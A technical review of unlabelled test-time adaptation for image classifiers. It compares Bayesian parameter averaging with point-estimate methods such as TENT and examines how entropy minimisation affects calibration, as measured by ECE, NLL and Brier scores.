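# Averaging over parameters or using a point estimate: Bayesian uncertainty in online adaptation without labels

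## Adapting a classifier without labels, and how its confidence is scored

An image classifier, now almost always a neural network, takes a picture and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list, such as 0.7 for car and 0.2 for truck. The probabilities depend on the network's parameters, often millions of numbers, which training adjusts until the outputs fit a large set of labelled pictures. The parameters usually stay fixed after training. Test-time adaptation continues to change them while the classifier is in use, using the incoming unlabelled pictures and usually without access to the training data.

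Most methods keep a single setting of the parameters, called a point estimate, and overwrite it as pictures arrive. A Bayesian method instead keeps a probability distribution over settings and averages their predictions. Settings that fit the training data about equally well may give different predictions for an unfamiliar picture, and the average is then less confident than the prediction from a typical single setting. Whether averaging is worth the extra computation when there are no labels depends on what the adaptation changes and how confidence is scored, so this section explains those first.

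### Fog, noise and covariate shift

Suppose a roadside camera feeds a classifier whose training used only clear-weather photographs. One morning fog comes in. In the evening the light drops and the sensor starts to produce grainy images. A truck in fog is still a truck, so the rule linking pictures to labels has stayed the same and only the pictures have changed. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, give the usual definition of this situation, covariate shift. For a picture $x$, its label $y$, a source distribution $p_s$ (training) and a target distribution $p_t$ (use), it requires

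$$p_s(x)\neq p_t(x),\qquad p_s(y\mid x)=p_t(y\mid x).$$

Corrales and Ríos Insua (2026) point out in *A probabilistic framework for online test-time adaptation* that a classifier that was right about every possible picture would lose no accuracy under such a shift. Real classifiers are accurate only near their training data. Other kinds of shift change the rule that links pictures to labels. In their survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*, Maharana, Mishra and colleagues (2026) give the example of road-surface features that indicate "safe" in dry weather and "unsafe" in wet. The adaptation literature mostly leaves these shifts aside.

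The standard test sets come from *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019). To make ImageNet-C, they took the validation pictures of ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, and applied 15 artificial corruptions in four groups (noise, blur, weather and digital artefacts). Each corruption has five severities, so there are 75 corrupted versions of the same pictures. The Gaussian noise imitates a sensor in low light, and an algorithm generates different fog for each picture. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C apply the same corruptions to two collections of much smaller pictures, with ten and a hundred classes. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to test how classifiers handle corruptions they weren't prepared for.

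These sets are convenient but narrow. Every corrupted image still belongs to a known class, and the usual test on a changing stream presents the corruptions in a fixed order, all at the highest severity. Maharana and colleagues advise treating the results as performance under controlled covariate shift, not as a forecast of performance on images from a camera on a real road.

### What happens to each batch

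In online adaptation, images arrive in batches, commonly of one or two hundred. The system must label each batch immediately, may learn from it (usually with a single update), and then discards it. It never receives the correct labels. In the harder, continual version, the image conditions change without warning, for example from fog to something else, and the parameters are not reset.

The cheapest thing to adapt is a set of stored averages. Many image networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which standardise each channel of the network's intermediate activations (a channel is the output of one learned filter) and then rescale it. For an activation $g$ the layer computes

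$$\hat g=\gamma\,\frac{g-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta .$$

Training learns the scale $\gamma$ and the shift $\beta$, while the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ are statistics of the training pictures. Fog moves the activations, so the stored $\mu$ and $\sigma$ no longer fit, and every later layer receives values outside the range it was trained on. One can recompute $\mu$ and $\sigma$ on the foggy pictures without a loss function or gradient. Schneider and colleagues did this to ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, and its accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 50.7%.

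That figure assumes 50,000 pictures with the same corruption. When few are available, Schneider and colleagues mix old and new statistics,

$$\bar\mu=\frac{N}{N+n}\,\mu_s+\frac{n}{N+n}\,\mu_t ,$$

and likewise for the variance, where $n$ counts the new pictures and $N$ sets how many pictures the stored statistics should count for. With $n=8$ accuracy still reached 48.6%. The gain does depend on the network. It vanished for models that had first trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, and the largest of those got slightly worse.

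### TENT

The basic method that learns from the unlabelled pictures is TENT, short for test entropy, from Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*. Entropy measures how spread out a prediction is:

$$H=-\sum_c p(c\mid x,\theta)\,\log p(c\mid x,\theta),$$

where $c$ runs over the classes and $\theta$ stands for the parameters. With two classes, a 60/40 prediction has entropy 0.67 and a 90/10 prediction 0.33; a prediction of complete certainty has zero. TENT changes the parameters so as to make this number smaller. For each batch it does the following:

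1. Run the pictures through the network, computing $\mu$ and $\sigma$ afresh from this batch at every normalisation layer, and output the predictions.
2. Compute the gradient of the batch's entropy with respect to every $\gamma$ and $\beta$.
3. Take a small step downhill, $\gamma\leftarrow\gamma-\eta\,\partial H/\partial\gamma$ and $\beta\leftarrow\beta-\eta\,\partial H/\partial\beta$, with $\eta$ the step size, and go on to the next batch.

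The current batch therefore affects its own predictions through the statistics, but the gradient step affects only the next batch. Some other methods take the step before predicting. Corrales and Ríos Insua argue that this is legitimate because the current pictures carry information about the shift and no labels are used. However, it means that two "online" methods may have used different amounts of data when they predict.

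Wang and colleagues observed that predictions with lower entropy were more often right, even on corrupted pictures, which is a reason to train for confidence. But a network can minimise entropy on a single picture by putting all the probability on whichever class is already ahead. TENT makes this shortcut harder by optimising over a whole batch through parameters that all the pictures share, and by changing less than 1% of the parameters. The shortcut is still possible, because a network that assigns every picture to the same class with certainty also has zero entropy. When Wang and colleagues let the method update all the weights, it never beat the unadapted network. Zhou and Levine (2021), in *Training on Test Data with Bayesian Adaptation for Covariate Shift*, later adapted whole networks, with an added term that keeps them near the solution found in training.

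On ImageNet-C, TENT cut the error to 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for recomputed statistics alone. But it can also increase the error, as it did from 71.3% to 79.8% when a network trained on handwritten digits was given photographs of house numbers.

The figures that Maharana and colleagues give for a continual run on CIFAR-10-C are more relevant to the roadside camera. On Gaussian noise, the first corruption in the stream, the unadapted network gets 72.3% of pictures wrong, recomputing the statistics lowers the error to 28.1%, and TENT lowers it to 24.8%. On fog, the tenth, the errors are 26.0%, 15.3% and 18.6% respectively, so TENT does worse than recomputing the statistics, which involves no learning. This is probably because $\gamma$ and $\beta$ by then carry the effects of updates on nine other corruptions, while the recomputed statistics don't depend on earlier data. TENT's loss also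 rewards confidence whether or not the answer is right.

Newer vision networks often use layer normalisation, which computes its statistics within each image and so has no stored averages to replace. Maharana and colleagues blame this for one case where TENT did worse than no adaptation, on a transformer that labels street scenes pixel by pixel. But TENT's gradient step can still run on such networks, and *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) found TENT less sensitive to small batches on them than on networks with batch normalisation.

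### One setting or a weighted average

TENT ends each step with one setting of the parameters and predicts with it. The Bayesian alternative starts from the posterior, the distribution over settings after taking the labelled training set $D$ into account:

$$p(\theta\mid D)\;\propto\;p(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(y_i\mid x_i,\theta).$$

The prior $p(\theta)$ says how plausible a setting was beforehand, and the product says how well it accounts for the training labels. To classify a new picture $x$, one averages the predictions of all settings, weighted by the posterior:

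$$p(y\mid x,D)=\int p(y\mid x,\theta)\,p(\theta\mid D)\,d\theta .$$

Averaging predictions over the posterior distribution of the parameters is called marginalising, or Bayesian model averaging. The plug-in prediction is $p(y\mid x,\hat\theta)$ for one chosen setting $\hat\theta$, such as the setting with the highest posterior density (the MAP estimate). Corrales and Ríos Insua describe the plug-in as a special case of marginalising, in which all the probability is on a single point.

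Suppose only three parameter settings are plausible, with posterior weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and for a foggy picture they give "car" probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.10. The plug-in prediction from the most probable setting is 0.95, while the posterior-weighted average is 0.765.

A point estimate can express uncertainty because it outputs probabilities, but it doesn't account for other parameter settings that might have been right. Suppose fog has erased everything that distinguishes a car from a truck. Every sensible setting then gives 50/50, and more training data wouldn't help. This ambiguity in the input is called aleatoric uncertainty. Now suppose the picture is clear enough, but half of the plausible settings give "car" a probability of 0.95 and the other half give "truck" a probability of 0.95. The average is again 50/50, but the uncertainty is now about the parameters (epistemic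 uncertainty), and more labelled data could resolve it. Subtracting the mean entropy of the separate predictions from the entropy of their average distinguishes the two cases. The result is zero for the foggy picture and about 0.49, out of a possible 0.69, for the clear one.

The posterior above contains only labelled examples. Zhou and Levine stress the consequence: in this standard model a thousand unlabelled foggy pictures leave the distribution over $\theta$ exactly where it was. Bayesian adaptation needs some further assumption that ties the pictures to the parameters. Given one, the online prediction for batch $t$ becomes, in Corrales and Ríos Insua's notation,

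$$p(\mathcal Y_t\mid \mathcal X_{1:t},D_S)=\int p(\mathcal Y_t\mid \mathcal X_t,\theta_t)\,p(\theta_t\mid \mathcal X_{1:t},D_S)\,d\theta_t ,$$

with $\mathcal X_{1:t}$ the pictures so far, $\mathcal Y_t$ the labels to predict and $D_S$ the source training set.

Nobody can compute this integral for a large network, and published methods use different parts of the Bayesian approach. Some average the predictions of a few parameter settings, such as the separately trained members of a deep ensemble. Others use the posterior only to limit the updates, then predict with one setting. Others carry a distribution over parameters from batch to batch. A method can do any one of these without the others, so evidence that one helps isn't evidence that the others do.

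### Scoring confidence

A classifier's confidence is the probability it gives to its top class. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a classifier perfectly calibrated if its confidence always matches how often it is right: out of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, one expects 80 to be correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) estimates the departure from this. It sorts the $n$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin $B_m$:

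$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr| .$$

The other two common measures are the negative log-likelihood (NLL) and the Brier score, which look at each prediction separately:

$$\mathrm{NLL}=-\frac1n\sum_{i}\log p(y_i\mid x_i),\qquad \mathrm{Brier}=\frac1n\sum_{i}\sum_{c}\bigl(p(c\mid x_i)-\mathbf 1[y_i=c]\bigr)^2 ,$$

where the bracket is 1 for the true class and 0 otherwise. Lower is better for all three. NLL and the Brier score are proper scoring rules: in expectation, the way to minimise them is to report the true probabilities. Authors differ on the Brier score's scale. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, divide it by the number of classes. Zhou and Levine evidently don't, because they report values near 0.98 on CIFAR-100-C, where division by 100 would cap the score at 0.02.

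Here is a small example. The camera takes ten pictures, six of cars and four of trucks, and those are the only two classes.

| Classifier | Accuracy | ECE | NLL | Brier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always gives car 0.6, truck 0.4 | 60% | 0 | 0.673 | 0.480 |
| Confidence 0.80, nine right | 90% | 0.10 | 0.362 | 0.200 |
| Confidence 0.90, nine right | 90% | 0 | 0.325 | 0.180 |
| Confidence 0.99, nine right | 90% | 0.09 | 0.470 | 0.196 |

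The classifier in the top row predicts the base rate for every picture. Such a classifier is perfectly calibrated but useless, as Ovadia and colleagues point out in general terms. Its ECE is better than that of a classifier that is right nine times out of ten, but it ranks last on both NLL and the Brier score.

ECE and the Brier score are slightly better in the row with confidence 0.99 than in the row with 0.80, while NLL is clearly better at 0.80. This difference comes entirely from the one mistake, where the loss is $-\log 0.2=1.6$ if the classifier gave the true class probability 0.2, and 4.6 if it gave it 0.01. Ovadia and colleagues list this weight on extreme probabilities as a drawback of NLL, but it also makes NLL informative for a method like TENT, which pushes confidence up.

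Reporting accuracy next to ECE exposes a classifier that always predicts the base rates. It doesn't expose one that keeps its answers but replaces every top probability with its overall accuracy, a loophole described in *JUCAL* (2026), which proposes a calibration method of its own. If the camera's classifier is right 95% of the time in clear weather and 65% in fog, and half the pictures are foggy, then a constant confidence of 0.8 gives an ECE of zero at unchanged accuracy. But it removes the warning about foggy pictures that the confidence was meant to provide. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) notes that ECE with accuracy cannot expose such behaviour, and that several influential papers report little else. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) explains that binning also makes the ECE estimate biased and heavily dependent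 on the number of bins. Small differences in ECE between papers therefore mean little.

*Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (2024) concludes that classifiers should be evaluated only with proper scoring rules, and that calibration measures should be used only to decide whether to recalibrate. This seems too strict for adaptation, because a proper score mixes calibration with accuracy. Ovadia and colleagues decompose the Brier score into uncertainty minus resolution plus reliability. Uncertainty depends only on the mix of labels, resolution grows as predictions depart from the base rate on the right inputs, and reliability is the penalty for miscalibration. For the base-rate forecaster in the table, this is $0.48-0+0$. Adaptation usually makes a network right more often in fog, which raises resolution. Its Brier score can then improve even as its confidence drifts further from its accuracy,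 and detecting that drift requires a calibration measure alongside the score.

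## Measured confidence of models adapted as a single point estimate

The usual argument for using a distribution over parameters, despite the extra overhead, is that a single adapted model becomes overconfident. This is plausible for TENT, because its loss falls whenever a prediction becomes more certain. But a network may already be overconfident before it adapts, and adaptation often raises accuracy along with confidence, so testing the claim requires measuring the same network's confidence and accuracy before and after adaptation.

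### What the entropy gradient does to a prediction

Take the roadside camera's two classes. Let $\eta$ be the logit, the network's raw score for "truck" over "car", so that $\pi=1/(1+e^{-\eta})$ is the probability of a truck. A positive logit means the network answers "truck", a negative one "car". The entropy is $H=-\pi\log\pi-(1-\pi)\log(1-\pi)$. Its derivative with respect to $\pi$ is $\log\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}=-\eta$, and $d\pi/d\eta=\pi(1-\pi)$, so

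$$\frac{dH}{d\eta}=-\eta\,\pi(1-\pi),\qquad \eta\;\leftarrow\;\eta+\alpha\,\eta\,\pi(1-\pi)$$

for a descent step of size $\alpha$. The added term always has the same sign as $\eta$, so each step moves the logit further from zero. The true label appears nowhere in the formula.

Suppose the network gives "truck" a probability of 0.9, a logit of about 2.2. An entropy minimization step with $\alpha=1$ raises the logit to 2.4 and the probability to 0.92, whether the picture shows a truck or a car. With labels, the gradient of the usual loss is $\pi-y$, where $y=1$ for a truck and 0 for a car, so a step of the same size would lower the logit by 0.9 if the picture showed a car. The entropy gradient is strongest at a confidence of about 0.82 and weakens as confidence approaches 1, but it never changes direction. Minimizing entropy therefore raises the confidence of even a perfectly calibrated classifier.

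This doesn't yet prove that adaptation harms calibration, because TENT adjusts shared parameters and can't set logits one at a time. To first order, a step on a batch of $B$ pictures changes the logit of picture $i$ by

$$\Delta\eta_i\approx\frac{\alpha}{B}\sum_j k_{ij}\,\eta_j\,\pi_j(1-\pi_j),\qquad k_{ij}=\nabla_\theta\eta_i\cdot\nabla_\theta\eta_j .$$

The picture's own term ($j=i$) pushes its logit away from zero, since $k_{ii}$ can't be negative. The other pictures' terms can outweigh it and move the logit across zero. This changes the answer, which is how accuracy can improve. Calibration then gets worse only if confidence grows faster than accuracy, and a network that starts out underconfident may become better calibrated for a while.

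A similar problem occurs in semi-supervised learning, where a network trains on a few labelled pictures and many unlabelled ones. *Do Not Trust What You Trust* finds that methods that train on their own confident predictions are significantly miscalibrated. A potential cause, it suggests, is that they minimise a quantity closely related to entropy.

### Calibration error during a run of TENT

The most direct measurement comes from Nam, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation*. They ran TENT on CIFAR-10-C images with Gaussian noise and drew reliability diagrams, which plot accuracy against confidence bin by bin, for the initial and final models. The calibration error tripled as the model became more overconfident. Measured over a sliding window of the stream, the error rose monotonically as updates accumulated.

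The steady rise in ECE under TENT is good evidence that the updates caused it, because a frozen network would have roughly constant error on a single corruption with pictures in random order. This evidence covers only one method and one type of noise, however. On a changing stream, a rise in ECE may come from the pictures instead of the learning. In a second experiment, Nam and colleagues froze the network and ran it through all 15 corruptions in turn, and its ECE fluctuated a lot although no parameter changed. The first and last 1,000 pictures both gave an ECE of about 20%, but their reliability diagrams looked markedly different.

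A third measurement, which is harder to interpret, gives ECE separately for TENT's right and wrong predictions on CIFAR-10-C. Both values rise with the severity of the corruption. Among right predictions, accuracy is 1 in every bin, so ECE is one minus the mean confidence, and a rise means that the network became less confident in its correct answers. Among wrong predictions, ECE equals the mean confidence, so a rise means more misplaced confidence. Together the two results suggest that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones less well on badly corrupted images, which is not the same as general overconfidence.

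Their repair is Style Invariance as a Correctness Likelihood (SICL). It leaves the adaptation alone and replaces the confidence that the network outputs. SICL treats the mean and standard deviation of each channel in an early layer as the picture's "style", adds random noise to them, and runs 20 such variants through the rest of the network. The share of variants that keep the original answer, $\gamma_{\text{style}}$, is the first estimate of confidence. A network that has collapsed onto one class would score perfectly on this test, so SICL also distorts the standardised activations, which stand for the content, and records how often the answer survives that. The final confidence is

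$$\gamma_{\text{style}}\,(1-\gamma_{\text{content}}).$$

The method therefore assigns low confidence to an answer that persists after the content is removed. It does not change the predicted class, and it needs no gradients or labels.

For TENT on a ResNet-50, with the CIFAR-10-C corruptions taken one at a time, SICL had an average ECE of 6.4%. Dividing all logits by a constant fitted on clean pictures gave 22.7%, and PseudoCal, which fits that constant on synthetic mixtures of the test pictures, gave 9.4%. Dropout sampling, which switches off random parts of the network and averages the resulting predictions, gave 16.3%. SICL had the lowest ECE in 63 of 72 settings and was on average 13 percentage points better than the other methods, but that average includes one method with calibration errors above 50% in many settings. The comparison omits TENT's uncorrected confidence, so it doesn't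 show how much each method improves on it. The reported ECE is also an average over separate batches. With few pictures in a bin, accuracy and confidence differ by chance, and these differences add to the ECE, so the reported values are probably too high.

Dropout is a crude way of averaging over parameter settings, and here it did worse than a method that perturbs the image's features and keeps the parameters fixed. Nam and colleagues left out ensembles of separately trained networks because they require too much computation. The results support the premise that TENT makes a single model overconfident, but also suggest that one can correct much of this overconfidence without a posterior.

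### Why long runs fail

In *The Entropy Enigma*, Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) ran TENT on a ResNet-50 for 50,000 updates. Accuracy first rose and later fell, with a turning point that depended on the images.

To explain this, the paper examines the embeddings, the vectors that the network computes for each picture just before the final classification. It measures how tightly the embeddings cluster and how far the clusters lie from the average embeddings of the classes on clean pictures. The clusters tightened in both phases, in more than 98% of cases. In the first phase they stayed near the clean class averages, and tighter clustering went with higher accuracy (correlation 0.70). In the second phase they drifted away, and the further they drifted, the more accuracy fell (correlation −0.79).

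Adaptation helps largely because shared parameters reorganise the embeddings, as the terms with $j\neq i$ above allow. The intuition behind TENT was that a network improves by reinforcing predictions that are mostly right. Press and colleagues tested this on pictures with moderate Gaussian noise by removing every picture that the network initially classified correctly and adapting on the rest. Accuracy on held-out pictures still rose by 10.5 points, compared with 12.4 when they removed nothing. It rose by 7.9 points even when they removed every picture whose true class was among the network's top ten guesses.

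Press and colleagues measured accuracy and embeddings, not calibration. But if confidence keeps rising after accuracy peaks, the gap between them must widen, and both the loss and the tightening clusters suggest that this happens. In *COME*, Zhang, Bian and colleagues (2025) go further, arguing that overconfidence itself causes the collapse that entropy minimisation tends to end in. The drifting embeddings are consistent with that account but don't establish it, because confidence and drift grow over the same updates.

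Confidence is a poor guide to accuracy even before a model is adapted. Press and colleagues used mean confidence to estimate a ResNet-50's accuracy on 23 sets of unfamiliar images, and the estimate was off by 26 percentage points on average. Their own method counts how many images change predicted class during adaptation, giving more weight to those the model initially classified with high confidence. Its estimate was off by less than 6 points.

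### Smaller effects after a short adaptation

Calibration results reported only after adaptation can't show what adaptation changed. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (2024) reports ECEs of 35.6% and 27.6% for two existing methods on a vision transformer, but part of that error may have been there before adaptation. *The Over-Certainty Phenomenon in Modern UDA Algorithms* (Amin and Kim, 2024) reports results from both before and after adaptation, and its shifts are larger than fog or noise. Amin and Kim trained on some styles of picture (photographs, cartoons, sketches and so on) and tested on another, and did the same with three collections of digits. Each method adapted for a single iteration. The table gives the paper's averages before and after TENT.

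| Pictures and network | Accuracy (%) | ECE (%) | Entropy (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits, small network | 58.9 → 64.5 | 30.1 → 26.2 | 0.44 → 0.40 |
| PACS (7 classes), MobileNet | 84.1 → 84.8 | 11.1 → 10.8 | 0.18 → 0.16 |
| PACS, EfficientNet | 87.3 → 88.0 | 10.5 → 10.1 | 0.08 → 0.07 |
| Home Office (65 classes), MobileNet | 56.7 → 57.9 | 24.2 → 24.1 | 0.82 → 0.78 |
| Home Office, EfficientNet | 66.5 → 68.4 | 19.8 → 21.1 | 0.64 → 0.46 |

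Entropy fell in every row, as expected from the loss, but ECE rose in only one. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its mean confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. On that assumption, confidence on the digits rose by about 1.5 points and accuracy by 5.5, so the gap between them narrowed. For EfficientNet on Home Office, the gap widened because confidence rose by 3.2 points and accuracy by only 1.9.

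Amin and Kim's claim of over-certainty is therefore mostly a comparison with the calibration that was achievable. Their method trains the network on softened versions of its predictions, and softens more where the entropy is high or the logits are small. It lowered the ECE of the Home Office EfficientNet to between 6% and 7%, with more than twice the entropy of the unadapted network. They acknowledge that lower entropy sometimes improved calibration, but argue that the result was still worse than it could have been. The abstract of the journal version, Amin and Kim (2025), *The Over-Certainty Phenomenon in Modern Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*, also describes the calibration as "sub-optimal", and adds NLL to the measures on which their method does best. These networks were badly overconfident before TENT adapted them, and a single iteration made little difference. That fits with Press and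 colleagues' first phase, in which accuracy is still rising.

The experiments also include an adapted network that is partly underconfident. T3A, another method in the comparison, has no entropy loss and replaces the final layer's weights with running averages of the embeddings assigned to each class. On Home Office with MobileNet, it raised ECE from 24.2% to 33.5%, a larger increase than TENT caused anywhere in the table. On the digits, however, it raised the mean entropy to 1.87 bits, which with ten classes limits mean confidence to about 0.69. Accuracy was 0.62 and ECE was 0.27, so at least 0.10 of that ECE must come from bins where confidence was too low. ECE alone does not show this underconfidence because it takes absolute values. A method that always lowers confidence, as averaging over disagreeing settings tends to do, would worsen calibration in those bins.

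### Prompt tuning

A newer line of work adapts vision-language models such as CLIP, which classifies a picture by comparing it with a short text prompt for each class ("a photo of a truck"). Test-time prompt tuning keeps the network fixed and adjusts the numerical representation of the prompt. For each picture, it makes many altered copies, keeps those with the most confident predictions, averages their probabilities, and takes a step that lowers the entropy of the average. The result is still a single point estimate, but of the prompt rather than the network's parameters.

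Test-time prompt tuning clearly worsened CLIP's calibration in *Rethinking the Test-Time Prompt Tuning Objective from the Perspective of Calibration* (Choi, Jang and colleagues, 2026). Across ten image datasets, from aircraft to satellite images, tuning raised average accuracy from 63.4% to 64.6% and average ECE from 4.7% to 11.7%. ECE improved only on Caltech101, a dataset of everyday objects. On four variants of ImageNet, accuracy rose by nearly three points and ECE more than doubled, to 12.0%. CLIP began much better calibrated than Amin and Kim's networks and gained little accuracy on the ten datasets, so there was little to offset the added confidence.

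Choi and colleagues also directly tested the prediction from the entropy gradient. Tuning lowered the entropy of incorrect predictions almost as much as that of correct ones, by an average of 0.44 compared with 0.50. After tuning, wrong answers on a collection of textures had a mean confidence of 0.61.

They then kept the altered copies but changed the loss. The new loss moves the prediction for the original picture towards the average over the copies, and leaves that average uncertain when the copies disagree. Correct predictions still gained confidence, while the entropy of incorrect ones now rose by 0.14. Average ECE fell to 3.7%, below that of untuned CLIP, and accuracy was slightly higher than with ordinary prompt tuning. So in this setting the harm came from the entropy loss, not from using a single estimate of the prompt. Choi and colleagues measured calibration only with ECE and left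 NLL and the Brier score to future work, so it is unclear how severe the confident mistakes were.

### Language models rewarded for confidence

Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to language models, which write an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, they trained six models of up to eight billion parameters by reinforcement learning, without correct answers. The reward was the negative entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, averaged over the response. One seven-billion-parameter model improved from 76.2% to 82.3% on a set of competition mathematics problems, and from 11.0% to 27.0% on the much harder AIME problems. Rewarding only correct formatting raised its AIME score to just 15.6%, so better formatting doesn't explain the whole gain there. In most of these experiments the models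 trained on the test questions without the answers, much as TENT does with images.

The main experiments don't measure calibration. Prabhudesai and colleagues plot accuracy and confidence over training and show that the two rise together, which they take as support for using confidence as a reward. But both can rise while the gap between them widens. If accuracy went from 76% to 82% while confidence went from 80% to 98%, the curves would correlate almost perfectly, yet the gap would have grown from 4 points to 16. The results show that training on confidence can make a language model more accurate, but they don't show whether its confidence is still a reliable guide to its accuracy afterwards.

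A model adapted without labels as a single point estimate might be poorly calibrated, since overconfidence appears even when the reward depends on correct answers. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) finds severe overconfidence in language models trained with such rewards. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) attributes the problem to rewards that don't penalise guessing, and improves calibration by asking the model to state its confidence and adding a Brier score to the reward. Computing that score requires knowing whether each answer was right, so this method can't be used when adapting without labels.

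## The theoretical argument for averaging over parameters

Single adapted networks are overconfident, which is a reason to average the predictions of several. But unlabelled images don't change the standard posterior over the parameters, so the argument for averaging requires an extra assumption that makes them informative. The argument also relies on inequalities about averaged predictions, most of which require neither this assumption nor Bayesian inference.

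### Why unlabelled pictures carry no information in the standard model

A classifier models the label given the picture and leaves open where pictures come from. To complete the model, let $\phi$ stand for the parameters of whatever process produces the pictures, and let $\theta$ and $\phi$ be independent under the prior. Seeger (2000), in *Input-dependent Regularization of Conditional Density Models*, worked out the consequence. Write $X_D$ and $Y_D$ for the pictures and labels in the training set $D$, and $U$ for the unlabelled pictures. The likelihood splits into two factors,

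$$p(D,U\mid\theta,\phi)=p(Y_D\mid X_D,\theta)\;p(X_D,U\mid\phi),$$

and $U$ appears only next to $\phi$. Since the prior splits in the same way, $p(\theta\mid D,U)=p(\theta\mid D)$. Even complete knowledge of the process that produces the pictures would not change this.

Ganev and Aitchison (2020), in *Semi-supervised learning objectives as log-likelihoods in a generative model of data curation*, give a shorter proof for a single picture:

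$$p(\theta\mid x)=p(\theta)\sum_y p(y\mid x,\theta)=p(\theta),$$

because the class probabilities sum to one for every $\theta$. One setting may give "truck" 0.99 and another 0.5, but both imply with certainty that the picture has some label. Without the label, nothing favours one over the other.

Ignoring how the inputs cluster is sometimes an advantage. Ganev and Aitchison show a toy dataset in which the points form two clusters and the true class boundary cuts across both. A method that moves the boundary into the gap between the clusters misclassifies many points, while the standard model ignores the clusters and does fine.

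### Tying the parameters to the pictures

Seeger's repair is to drop the independence and give $\theta$ a prior $p(\theta\mid\phi)$ that depends on the input distribution. The posterior becomes

$$p(\theta\mid D,U)\;\propto\;p(Y_D\mid X_D,\theta)\int p(\theta\mid\phi)\,p(\phi\mid X_D,U)\,d\phi .$$

Unlabelled pictures now inform $\phi$ and, through it, $\theta$. The modeller chooses how the two are related. One of Seeger's examples is co-training, where one classifier of web pages uses the words on the page and another uses the words in links to it. If the right pair of classifiers must agree on every page that occurs, each unlabelled page rules out the pairs that disagree on it.

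Seeger also described a problem with this approach that the standard model does not have. If the link imposes a rigid constraint that the real data violate, the posterior concentrates on bad settings, and the effect usually gets stronger as unlabelled data accumulate.

Grandvalet and Bengio (2004), in *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization*, proposed the link that most test-time adaptation still depends on. Earlier theory for simple statistical models had found that unlabelled examples carry less information the more the classes overlap. Grandvalet and Bengio measure the overlap by the conditional entropy $H(Y\mid X)$, the entropy of the label given the picture, averaged over pictures. They require its expected value under the prior to equal some constant $c$. Among all priors that meet the requirement, they take the one with the highest entropy, which builds in as little else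 as possible. Solving this constrained problem gives

$$p(\theta,\phi)\;\propto\;\exp\bigl(-\lambda H(Y\mid X)\bigr),$$

where the multiplier $\lambda$ depends on $c$.

Computing $H(Y\mid X)$ exactly would require a model of all possible pictures. Grandvalet and Bengio avoid this by averaging over the pictures they have. The MAP estimate then maximises the log-likelihood of the labels minus $\lambda$ times the mean entropy. Averaging over the available pictures makes the prior depend on the data, and it fails for classifiers whose output changes abruptly between data points, so they add a smoothness penalty.

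In simulations with two classes in 50 dimensions, the entropy term lowered the average error of logistic regression from 14.9% to 14.1%. With every label known, the error would have been 10.4%. In another simulation, the true boundary ran through the middle of both clusters, so the assumption was false. The entropy term did almost no harm there, but only because cross-validation on labelled examples had set $\lambda$ close to zero. A classifier that adapts to fog has no labelled foggy pictures, so it cannot set $\lambda$ this way.

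### The posterior for a shifted test distribution

Zhou and Levine extended the model to covariate shift by giving the training pictures and the new pictures separate input distributions, $\phi$ and $\tilde\phi$. The same $\theta$ produces the labels in both. Their prior penalises label entropy under each distribution:

$$p(\theta\mid\phi,\tilde\phi)\;\propto\;p_0(\theta)\,\exp\bigl(-\alpha_s H_{\theta,\phi}(Y\mid X)\bigr)\,\exp\bigl(-\alpha H_{\theta,\tilde\phi}(Y\mid X)\bigr).$$

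Here $p_0$ is an ordinary prior that ignores the pictures, and $\alpha_s$ and $\alpha$ (which is no longer a step size) set the strength of the two penalties. Three steps turn this into something usable:

1. Replace both input distributions with the pictures at hand, as Grandvalet and Bengio did. For $n$ labelled and $m$ unlabelled pictures, and up to a constant,

$$\log p(\theta\mid D,U)=\log p_0(\theta)+\sum_{i=1}^n\log p(y_i\mid x_i,\theta)-\frac{\alpha_s}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n H(Y\mid x_i,\theta)-\frac{\alpha}{m}\sum_{j=1}^m H(Y\mid \tilde x_j,\theta).$$

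2. Set $\alpha_s=0$. The training labels already push the network towards confident predictions on the training pictures.
3. The prior and the label terms now add up to $\log p(\theta\mid D)$, apart from a constant. The training data will be gone by the time the network adapts, so fit an approximation $q(\theta)$ to this posterior during training and use it instead:

$$\log p(\theta\mid D,U)=\log q(\theta)-\frac{\alpha}{m}\sum_{j=1}^m H(Y\mid \tilde x_j,\theta)+\text{const}.$$

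TENT minimises the entropy term alone. The $\log q$ term holds the parameters near settings that fit the training labels.

The entropy term assumes that the pictures the classifier receives have unambiguous labels, even if nobody knows them. Zhou and Levine defend this assumption with the example of a classifier for automobiles and bicycles, which will mostly receive pictures of one or the other. The assumption is reasonable for the roadside camera in light fog. But when thick fog hides every difference between a car and a truck, the correct prediction is 50/50, and the prior penalises the parameter settings that give it.

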